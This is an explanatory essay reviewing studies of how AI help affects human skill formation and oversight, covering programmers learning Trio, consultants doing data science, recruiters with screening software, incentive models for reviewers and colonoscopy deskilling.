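The tutor helped when pupils made their own mistakes, which gave them a reason to find out what had gone wrong. Supporters of a fallible assistant hope its errors will do the same. If the tutor had then led pupils through the wrong steps, it would probably have wasted the opportunity.

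## Programmers and consultants doing unfamiliar work with AI

Programmers make frequent mistakes and often discover them within seconds, when the program stops and displays an error message. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn about an unfamiliar tool when an AI assistant can write the code for them. The assistant could produce a complete, correct solution to every task, so bad answers could not explain any harm to learning.

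The 52 participants used the programming language Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing asynchronous programs, which can do other work while they wait for something. Suppose a program needs three customers' records from a distant server, and each takes a second to arrive. Ordinary code waits for each record before requesting the next, so it takes three seconds. Asynchronous code sends all three requests without waiting for a reply, so it takes about one second.

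In Python, the programmer has to use the word `await` to mark the points where the program may switch to other work. The line `await trio.sleep(1)` makes a task pause for one second. Without `await`, Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, and displays a warning that something "was never awaited". A beginner can easily make this mistake because most Python functions run as soon as a program calls them.

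Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed a line every second while other parts of the program ran. In the second, they retrieved records and handled any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code. The researchers paid participants a flat $150 and asked them to work as fast as they could, although they knew a quiz would follow.

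Nobody could use AI for the quiz. Some of its 14 questions tested concepts, such as what happens to a task when a task it started fails. Others showed code and asked people to find the fault in it or say when each task would start and finish. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a web search. They wanted to test what a person needs in order to check an AI's code, so the quiz measures the ability to oversee AI more directly than a mathematics exam does.

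The AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent for people who had used the assistant and 67 per cent for those who had not. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01), which would put the average person without the assistant ahead of about 77 per cent of those with it. These averages differ by 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the comparison group's score, though Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 per cent. They also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points, so the exact figure is uncertain.

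The programmers with the assistant ended up knowing less and finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. However, all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 without the assistant ran out of time.

### Whose errors, and who fixes them

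The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find faults, and smallest on those that only required reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but a possible explanation from their screen recordings is that participants without the assistant ran into more errors while coding, with a median of three compared with one for those who had it. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant.

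Many of the errors were typing mistakes that taught people nothing about Trio. Others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people with the assistant ran into far fewer of these. One was a missing `await`. Another involved starting a task, where Trio needs the function's name and its inputs separately, as in `start_soon(get_user, 7)`. Writing `start_soon(get_user(7))` calls the function too early and produces an error message. To fix it, people have to work out the difference between a function and a call to it, which the quiz also tested.

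When an assistant supplies correct code, the programmer misses this practice. They see `await` in the right place but never see a timer fail to pause without it. When a similar fault appears later in someone else's code, they have never seen the symptom or traced it to its cause. The Bjorks' theory would predict a similar result, because the programmer has read a solution instead of producing one.

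This is still a hypothesis, as Anthropic acknowledges. The researchers did not control how many errors people encountered, and the comparison group also spent more time writing code, which might have helped even if they had made no mistakes. A better test would give some people correct code and others the same code with faults to repair, then compare how well they debug a week later.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a less accurate assistant might not help programmers learn, although it would bring the errors back. A warning about a programmer's own mistake usually corrects something they believed, but a warning about an `await` that the assistant left out may not. They can also paste the warning into the chat and ask for a correction, which lets them fix the error without having to understand it.

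Some participants worked in roughly this way. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
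| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The four people who kept asking the assistant to fix or verify their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. The seven who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they resolved them on their own and scored about as well as the people without AI. Working out the cause of an error therefore seems to matter more than encountering one.

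The twelve people in the three higher-scoring patterns averaged about 69 per cent, and the twelve in the other three averaged about 33 per cent. The first figure is close to the comparison group's average of 67 per cent, but this doesn't show that people lose nothing if they use an assistant well. People chose their own patterns, as they chose between hints and answers in the fraction experiment, and the most curious half of the comparison group might have scored well above 67 per cent. The best score in the table comes from just two people.

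Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores. A person can copy a line by hand without thinking about what it does.

### When the chatbot's code is wrong

*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* reports a 2023 experiment on what beginners do when most of an AI assistant's code is wrong. The 37 students, from an introductory course in Hamburg, had to make a given program crash in a particular way by finding the code that mishandled a missing value, and then fix the program. The researchers chose the exercise because the chatbot's model, GPT-3.5, was bad at it. Only seven of the 80 solutions it produced for the crash task were correct.

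These errors were unusually easy to notice because students could submit their code as often as they liked, and an automatic test immediately showed whether it worked. If noticing an assistant's mistakes were enough to make people think for themselves, these students should have done so.

Many of the 23 students who used the chatbot asked for a solution, submitted it, saw it fail, and then asked the chatbot for a correction, which usually failed too. Only two of their messages asked it to explain an answer they had found to be wrong. The chatbot's frequent apologies, up to 14 in one session, may have encouraged them to keep going, since earlier research found that people regain trust in a system when they get an explanation for its errors.

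None of the students submitted the chatbot's code as their first attempt, and many turned to it only after their own code had failed. But once they consulted it, they tended to replace their own work with its answers. When students revised their code without consulting the chatbot, the new version was on average 82 per cent similar to the old one, compared with 64 per cent when they had consulted it. Making a small change to their own code lets students test a particular idea about what is wrong with it. If they swap in a whole new solution and it also fails, they learn only that it doesn't work.

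A beginner may also draw the wrong lesson from an assistant's failure. One student read in the chatbot's reply that the code had no fault, decided that the researchers had set an impossible task, and ended the session. Another miscopied the chatbot's correct solution and spent nine minutes asking for unnecessary changes before submitting it properly.

The study did not test the students later, so we don't know how much they learned, and the students chose whether to use the chatbot. Current models would solve the exercise easily, but people will be in much the same position when they face a harder problem that neither they nor their assistant can solve.

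### How well the Trio result holds up

Because the Trio experiment had only 52 participants, its result is compatible with a wide range of true effects, from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations by a standard calculation. An accurate assistant could therefore hinder learning slightly or seriously. Chance may also have made the groups slightly unequal. On a short test of asynchronous programming before the experiment, six people in the comparison group got full marks, compared with three in the group with the assistant. Adjusting for how quickly people did a warm-up exercise hardly changed the result, but that exercise involved no asynchronous code.

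Before the main study, Shen and Tamkin ran a pilot with 20 other people and found a gap in the same direction, more than twice as large. This makes it somewhat less likely that the main result was a fluke, although the same researchers ran both studies with nearly the same materials. The smaller gap in the main study also suggests that early estimates in this field may shrink as samples grow.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. People who used the assistant might catch up after a month of working with Trio, or fall further behind if they kept giving the assistant the work. A 2023 experiment by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues included a test a week later, with mixed results. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* cites it among studies that found neutral or slightly positive effects on learners, but also reports that learners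 who had used a code generator later made significantly more errors when writing code from scratch.

Participants' incentives also differed from those in a job. They worked against the clock for a fixed fee and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. One participant who had the assistant felt they had become lazy about reading the library's introduction, and another had wanted to understand the library better but didn't think there was time. Programmers who must maintain their code for years have more reason to understand it, though many also work to deadlines.

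Many programmers have since moved from chat assistants to coding agents, which edit files directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to be worse for learning, because writing a question at least makes a person think about the task. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) by asking 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so these students had to write or adapt the program themselves.

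Students with the agent built a more accurate page in less time, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Novices with the agent submitted pages as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood their pages less well.

Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their own page, using only the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think the agent's users started with better code but understood it less, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. Among students whose first pages were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because a student who gets a page right without an agent is probably a better programmer than one who gets it right with an agent.

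Reviewing the agent's code did not make up for not writing it. Seven students accepted its changes one file at a time and averaged 78 per cent on the questions. Six let changes through by typing their next request without clicking to accept, and averaged 62 per cent. The seven who accepted changes file by file also knew more at the start, but they still averaged less than the students who had used the chatbot. One student who rarely reviewed the changes expected this to be harmful in the long run.

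The experiment supports the claim that agents leave people with less understanding than tools that make them write the code themselves. It does not show that agents are worse than an ordinary chat assistant, because this chatbot would not write a whole solution on request, as the Trio programmers' assistant would. The experiment also had no group working without AI, and it measured how well people understood their own program rather than whether they had gained a skill they could use on other programs.

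In a much larger experiment, reported in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools access to AI for tasks from their occupation. Some tasks were deliberately beyond the apprentices' training. AI raised performance on those by 26 to 31 percentage points and did not reduce the apprentices' immediate comprehension of the tasks.

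The German result makes it hard to argue that AI help always reduces people's understanding, but it is weaker evidence against the finding about debugging. Understanding a task just after completing it with AI is different from being able to do a similar one alone, or to find the fault in it, some weeks later. The apprentices may also have used AI more like the Trio participants who asked about concepts, and performance generally improved more among those who knew more about AI.

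### Consultants doing data science

Unlike the Trio programmers, most of the people Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* did not already know how to code. In spring 2024, the researchers gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group work that the firm would normally assign to a data scientist. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, describes the three tasks. In one, consultants wrote Python code to clean up two sets of sales data and identify the best customers. In another, they looked for mistakes in a statistical analysis and interpreted its results. In the third, they built a model to predict football matches from past results.

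Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks. A random half received short training in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could use it throughout. The others were trained to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. This group is a fairer comparison than one with no help, because people worked in a similar way before chatbots.

ChatGPT helped consultants most on the coding task, where those who used it scored an average of 14 percentage points below the firm's data scientists, while those with ordinary resources scored 63 points below. ChatGPT users outscored the other consultants by 20 points on the statistics task and 17 on the prediction task.

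The consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. One was about the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, and another was about selecting rows of data in Python. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used ChatGPT knew more than the others. They compare the technology to an exoskeleton, a frame that lets people lift heavy loads only while they wear it.

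A five-question test measures learning only roughly, and someone could learn a lot about cleaning data without getting better at questions about coin tosses. The test also compared the two groups with each other, not with what they had known before, so both may have learned something. About half of the 986 consultants assigned to a group dropped out before finishing, though at similar rates in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that using ChatGPT greatly improved the consultants' work without a comparable gain in knowledge, but weaker evidence that they learned nothing.

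Unlike the Trio programmers who used AI, the consultants who used it did not know less afterward than the comparison group. One possible reason is that the work was too hard for the consultants without ChatGPT to learn much from struggling with it. None of the consultants in that group got the coding task entirely right, whereas most of the Trio programmers without AI finished both of their tasks.

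The consultants who used ChatGPT became more overconfident in it, even though the researchers had designed the tasks so that it would get them wrong if it worked alone. The researchers had expected these consultants to become better judges of what it could do. Afterwards, all the consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven new problems. On all four that it could not solve, such as finding the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, those who had used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did.

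Perhaps they did not notice the assistant's errors, or noticed them but were more impressed by how much it had helped. Either way, they did not learn where it would fail from three hours of working with it, even though it could not finish the job alone. But the problems they had to judge were quite unlike the data science tasks, so they may still have learned something about its weaknesses in data science.

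### Are experienced programmers losing their skills?

The Trio and consulting experiments are evidence that people can fail to learn new skills when they work with AI. The programmers had never used the Trio library, and most of the consultants had little coding skill to lose, so neither study shows that AI makes skilled people worse at what they already know.

Even experienced programmers seem to be at risk of not learning new skills when they use AI. Of the 52 people in the Trio experiment, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. At every level of experience, those with the assistant scored lower on average than those without it. A senior engineer who relies on AI for all unfamiliar work could therefore fall behind even while keeping their existing skills.

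To detect skill decay, researchers would have to test experienced programmers without AI, let them work with coding agents for a year or so, and test them again. They would also need to follow similar programmers who kept writing code by hand, because skills can change for other reasons, such as promotion to a job with less coding. None of the experiments above did this.

Some of the research that people might cite as evidence of skill decay measures how well people learn a new skill. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that coding agents are causing a form of skill erosion that is invisible in the short term. It cites the lower quiz scores in the Trio experiment as support, but those quizzes tested a skill that people were still trying to acquire. The paper calls the problem underexamined, and its main contribution is a design for agents that teach programmers as they work.

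*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked the skill of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of handing work to AI tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the university-level ICPC. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further towards these signs of AI use tended to do better when working without AI.

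These are associations among people who chose how to practise, and they show slower improvement rather than a loss of skill. The difference between the groups fits the patterns in the Trio experiment, where some people used AI in place of practice and others used it to understand what they were doing. It also suggests that a study of highly selected programmers could miss a problem that is common among other people.

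Surveys are even weaker evidence. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent AI users did worse on measures of critical thinking and office workers reported putting in less effort when they used AI. But people who already find a task difficult may use AI more, and people who put in less effort have not necessarily lost the ability to put in more. Self-reports provide some information. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well. But it is easier to judge how well you understand a program you have just built than how your debugging compares with two years ago.

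As of the end of 2026, there is reasonable experimental evidence that AI can keep programmers from acquiring a skill, but only thin, indirect evidence that experienced programmers are losing skills they had. Better evidence will be hard to collect. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25 per cent in the second, despite stricter warnings. Few people are likely to give up AI for a year if many won't do so for an hour, and those who do may be unusual.

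A useful study would also have to test debugging separately from reading code. Someone who reviews an agent's code every day still practises reading code but may seldom trace a fault to its cause without help, so a code-reading test might not detect that they had lost the ability to debug. Losing that ability would be more serious than forgetting syntax, because they could look up syntax in seconds and still be able to oversee an agent.

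## Recruiters given better and worse screening software

The programmers in each of these experiments worked with a single assistant, so the results cannot show how a more or less accurate one would have affected them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) varied the accuracy of an AI tool. People often cite the experiment as evidence that worse AI can lead to better work.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to consider only mathematical ability when deciding whether to interview each candidate. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and so could mark every decision right or wrong. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

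Three quarters of the recruiters, chosen at random, received recommendations from one of three AI tools, which Dell'Acqua calls "perfect", "good" and "bad". The perfect tool reported the right answer. The other two came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability. The good tool was the most accurate of these programs, and the bad tool combined two middling ones. The instructions gave recruiters their tool's accuracy and described the good tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the bad tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes".

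Each recruiter judged four applications alone and then eight with their tool, and found out after each one whether they had been right. The last 32 applications were the test, and recruiters got no feedback on them. They had to click to see each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure effort by clicks as well as time spent. The results in the table are calculated from Dell'Acqua's estimates and cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

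| AI tool | Stated accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Bad | about 75% | 75.4% | 3.1 (0.2 to 6.0) | 30 |
| Good | about 85% | 74.4% | 2.1 (−0.6 to 4.8) | 19 |
| Perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 12.5 (9.0 to 16.0) | 19 |

Recruiters with the bad AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the good AI, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The evidence for the bad AI comes from a second measure, which also considered recruiters' confidence. A decision made with extreme confidence scored 10 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. The bad AI's users averaged about 7.4 and the good AI's users about 7.2, a difference on the border of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

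The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent one and a half times as long on each application as those with no AI, although they did not open significantly more of the application. Those with the good AI spent about as long as those with none. "Falling asleep" is therefore a misleading description, because the bad AI raised people's effort above its normal level, while the good AI did not measurably reduce it.

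### Why better software might lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua explains the idea with a formal model in which people put in effort only when they expect the benefit to outweigh it. Suppose a recruiter earns $1 for each right decision and can always find the right answer by studying the application, which takes 20 cents' worth of effort. If the software is wrong 25 per cent of the time, studying an application earns an extra 25 cents on average, so the recruiter studies them all and gets every decision right. If the software is wrong only 15 per cent of the time, studying earns an extra 15 cents, so the recruiter accepts every recommendation and gets 85 per cent right, which is worse than with the less accurate software. But if studying takes 30 cents' worth of effort, the recruiter accepts every recommendation from either program and gets 85 per cent right with the better one and 75 per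 cent with the worse one.

Dell'Acqua's model is less abrupt, because the software is surer about some candidates than others. It gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. If half of all candidates are good enough to interview, the chance that a particular candidate is good enough is

$$P(s)=\frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1}+(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

where *a* is the software's precision. When *a* is 1, the score is useless and the chance is always one half. As *a* rises, the chance moves towards 0 or 1 for most candidates. Finding the right answer costs the recruiter *C*, as a share of what a right decision is worth, so they make the effort only when the chance lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. More precise software leaves fewer candidates in that range. The recruiter accepts its answer for the rest, and it is occasionally wrong.

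The software alone would be right 75 per cent of the time with *a* = 2 and 87.5 per cent of the time with *a* = 3. If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter studies 80 per cent of candidates when using the weaker software and 41 per cent when using the better, and joint accuracy falls from 99 to 98.4 per cent. If *C* is 0.3, joint accuracy instead rises from 91 to about 94 per cent.

The loss is small because the recruiter skips the candidates for whom the software's confidence is highest and its error rate is lowest. A large loss, as in the first example, occurs only when the software doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful.

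The model does not explain why recruiters with the bad AI worked longer than recruiters with no AI, since a recruiter without software would already be studying every candidate. Perhaps recruiters with the bad AI knew it made mistakes and looked again when its assessment differed from theirs.

### Whether the recruiters' effort added anything

In the model, effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and argues that the same tension exists if effort only makes people more accurate. But the recruiters who worked without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time, worse than either the good or the bad AI would have done alone.

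Jason Collins's main criticism of the experiment, in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), rests on comparing the recruiters with the AI working alone. The bad AI alone was right about 75 per cent of the time, and so were the recruiters who used it, so their extra effort did not improve accuracy. The good AI alone was right about 85 per cent of the time, but its users managed only 74 per cent. They would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

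The good AI's users accepted about 74 of every 100 recommendations and were right 74 per cent of the time, which implies that they corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and replaced about 18 of its 85 right answers with wrong ones. The bad AI's users accepted only 53 of every 100, and the same calculation implies that they corrected nearly all of its errors. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72 per cent of the time when working alone, so these acceptance rates may not be a simple count of agreement. The perfect AI's users are a clearer case, because they knew it was almost never wrong and still lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy by overruling it.

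Other researchers have found similar behaviour. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which an AI tool outperformed about three quarters of radiologists, yet access to it did not improve radiologists' average performance. They gave the AI too little weight and overlooked that its predictions were often based on the same information as their own judgements. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to doubts about the AI. It also reports that people made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. Its best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, which supports Collins only in part.

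Collins's remedy works best when the employer already knows how accurate the AI is and expects it to stay that way. Dell'Acqua points out that some job applicants use websites to get their résumés past screening software. An employer might want a recruiter to notice such applicants even if the recruiter makes ordinary decisions slightly worse. The experiment included no such applicants, so it cannot show how well an attentive recruiter would spot them.

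Collins also objects that the instructions varied the praise along with the accuracy. In eight applications, the good AI would typically make about one mistake and the bad AI about two, so recruiters could learn little about their tool from practice and had to rely mostly on the description. If "very well" and "a few mistakes" made people less careful, an employer could keep the better software and describe it more modestly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

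### What remains of the popular version

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking". It gives each tool's accuracy but not the recruiters', so readers cannot see that the good AI alone would have done better than the recruiters using it. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, but in Dell'Acqua's estimates they did slightly better than those with none.

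Recruiters with the better AI rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, although an extract from the book on Big Think says they "blindly followed" it. The extract also says that they did not improve over time, while recruiters with the worse AI improved their own skills. The results for the first and second halves of the main task do not support Dell'Acqua's statement that users of the worse AI learned to work with it better. Their advantage over recruiters with no AI went from 3.3 points in the first half to 3.1 in the second, while the advantage for users of the better AI went from 1.9 to 2.5.

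The experiment measured recruiters' effort and accuracy on the job but didn't test their skill afterwards. They judged four applications alone at the start, and those given a tool then kept it until the end, so we don't know whether either AI left them better or worse at judging candidates without it.

There is good evidence that recruiters took more time when their software was less accurate and was praised less. The evidence that this made their decisions better than those of recruiters with the better software is only weak. A company that chose the worse software for this reason would have given up ten points of accuracy that it could have had by following the better software.

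### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer could pay people more to keep checking a good AI. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani, who also led the Turkish mathematics experiment, and Gérard Cachon found that the cost of doing this rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from Wharton, the business school where both work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extended the result.

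In their model, the employer can see whether a reviewer's final answer is right but not how hard the reviewer looked. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is therefore right with probability

$$1-p\,(1-q(e))$$

A reviewer's effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. Suppose checking an answer takes effort the reviewer values at 50 cents and always catches an error. If the employer pays a reward for each right answer, checking raises the reviewer's expected pay by the reward times the probability that the AI is wrong. To make checking worthwhile, the reward must therefore be at least $10 if the AI errs once in 20 cases, and $500 if it errs once in a thousand. The employer also has to pay it almost every time, because almost every answer is right.

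Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p* under simple schemes like this one. More elaborate schemes may slow this growth, but the necessary pay still rises without limit if it depends only on whether answers are right. The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. An employer who could fine reviewers $500 for each missed error would not need to offer such large rewards, but few people would accept those terms. The model also leaves out professional pride and the fear of harming someone, so it cannot establish Wharton's plausible warning that professional norms alone are not enough.

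The employer could choose a less reliable AI, or use the better one and accept its occasional failures. Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI makes one error per thousand cases, and all its errors fall within a recognisable 2 per cent of cases. Within that 2 per cent, it makes one error in every 20 cases. The $10 reward is then enough again, and the employer needs to pay it only for those cases.

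Planted errors are another way to reduce the cost. Yin and colleagues propose that employers insert known mistakes into a small share of the AI's answers and pay a bonus for correcting them. With mistakes in 5 per cent of answers and a $10 bonus, a reviewer earns an average of 50 cents per check, however rare the AI's own errors are. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from natural ones, or they will look only for the planted ones.

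Paying people to think for themselves can also make them ignore good advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which two kinds of bonus for independent work reduced reliance on AI. On tasks where people were better than the AI, reliance fell from 22 per cent to between 13 and 15 per cent, but it also fell where the AI was better, from 73 per cent to between 30 and 52 per cent. Some participants solved tasks themselves just to get the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. A bonus that varied with how useful human input was on each task still improved overall performance.

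### Overestimating the AI

The reviewers in these models know how often the AI is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, consider workers who don't. In their model, a worker has *H* hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes *t*₀ hours to set up, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends *t* hours reviewing the result. The expected number of successes is

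$$\left(1-e^{-\alpha s-t}\right)\frac{H}{t+t_0}$$

*s* is the scale of the AI, and *α* is how much scale helps on this kind of task. Workers know *s* but have to guess *α*, perhaps from the AI's results on other tasks. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. Without AI, the worker can expect at most about 32 successes. With an AI that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on its own, a worker who knows this rate will review each project for about 49 minutes and can expect about 36 successes. But a worker who thinks the AI succeeds half the time will stop reviewing, start 100 projects and get 20 successes, fewer than without AI.

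Qi and Wang prove that a larger AI never reduces the number of successes if workers judge it correctly. If workers overestimate the AI enough, making it larger reduces successes within a certain range. If they underestimate it, a larger AI still helps, but by less. Qi and Wang therefore recommend that companies tell workers how well the AI performs on their own tasks and how often it fails.

That advice would not necessarily make each piece of work more accurate. In the example, a worker without AI succeeds on 68 per cent of projects, while one who judges the AI correctly succeeds on only 64 per cent, because that worker gives up some accuracy to complete more projects. This might suit a software company, but a hospital cannot make up for giving one child the wrong dose by treating more children.

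Overestimation does not easily explain the recruiters' results either. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was, and those with the good AI would have done better if they had trusted it more.

People who are bad at checking an AI's work risk the most by delegating too much to it. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a more capable AI can lower the quality of their work because they delegate more to it and miss its errors. Training in verification is most valuable for these workers. Qi and Wang's model treats the ability to correct errors as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that people lose that ability after years of relying on a good system.

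## Doctors and pilots after routine automation

Experienced doctors and airline pilots had their skills before automation took over part of the work, so studying them is a better test of skill decay than studying pupils or beginners. Some of the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through a patient's large bowel, mainly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if they are not removed.

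The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so comparing rates is informative only when the groups of patients are similar. The rate is still useful because patients whose doctor has a high rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy.

AI software can now mark anything in the camera's picture that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. In 20 randomised trials combined, it raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who were used to the software performed without it.

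Four Polish clinics introduced the AI software at the end of 2021, after which it was automatically on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction so that the doctors had time to get used to the software.

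Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) on days when the software was off. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk had expected a small effect at most and took the result as evidence of "a genuine change in behavior".

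It is less clear whether patients were worse off. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. They may have missed mostly smaller growths, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare in this study to settle the question.

### Whether the doctors changed or the patients did

Whether the software was on depended on the date, so comparing days with AI to days without it in the second period is fairly close to a randomised experiment. The comparison between the two periods is much weaker because every clinic got the software, leaving no comparison group to show what else had changed that winter.

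The mix of work changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the study's count.

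A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 15 per cent of younger ones. More of the patients in the second period were men, which would raise the rate. Adjusting for sex and whether patients were over 60 hardly changed the result. But the records did not give a reason for the colonoscopy in 37 per cent of cases, so the researchers could not fully adjust for that.

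The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, more than on days without AI but less than before the clinics had the software, though the second difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland, the rate for similar patients without AI would have been about 21 per cent, close to the 22.4 per cent that doctors found without it. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. But the numbers would look the same if the doctors had become less observant on all days and the software had made up for part of the loss.

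If the doctors did become less observant, some of the randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI. Doctors in those trials often work both with and without the software, so the trials may be comparing AI with doctors whom it has already affected.

The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but a clinic tends to do worse after an unusually good few months anyway. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility.

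### Forgetting how to look, or looking less

If the doctors did get worse at finding adenomas without AI, they probably had not forgotten how, because they were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without it. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when polyp-detection software was on, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for it to mark something. If watching this way became a habit, a doctor might continue it on days when the software was off. The Polish researchers did not record eye movements or how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not test this.

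In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This is reasonable while the software works, but they acknowledge that it becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills people need when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed trials to determine whether the effect was real.

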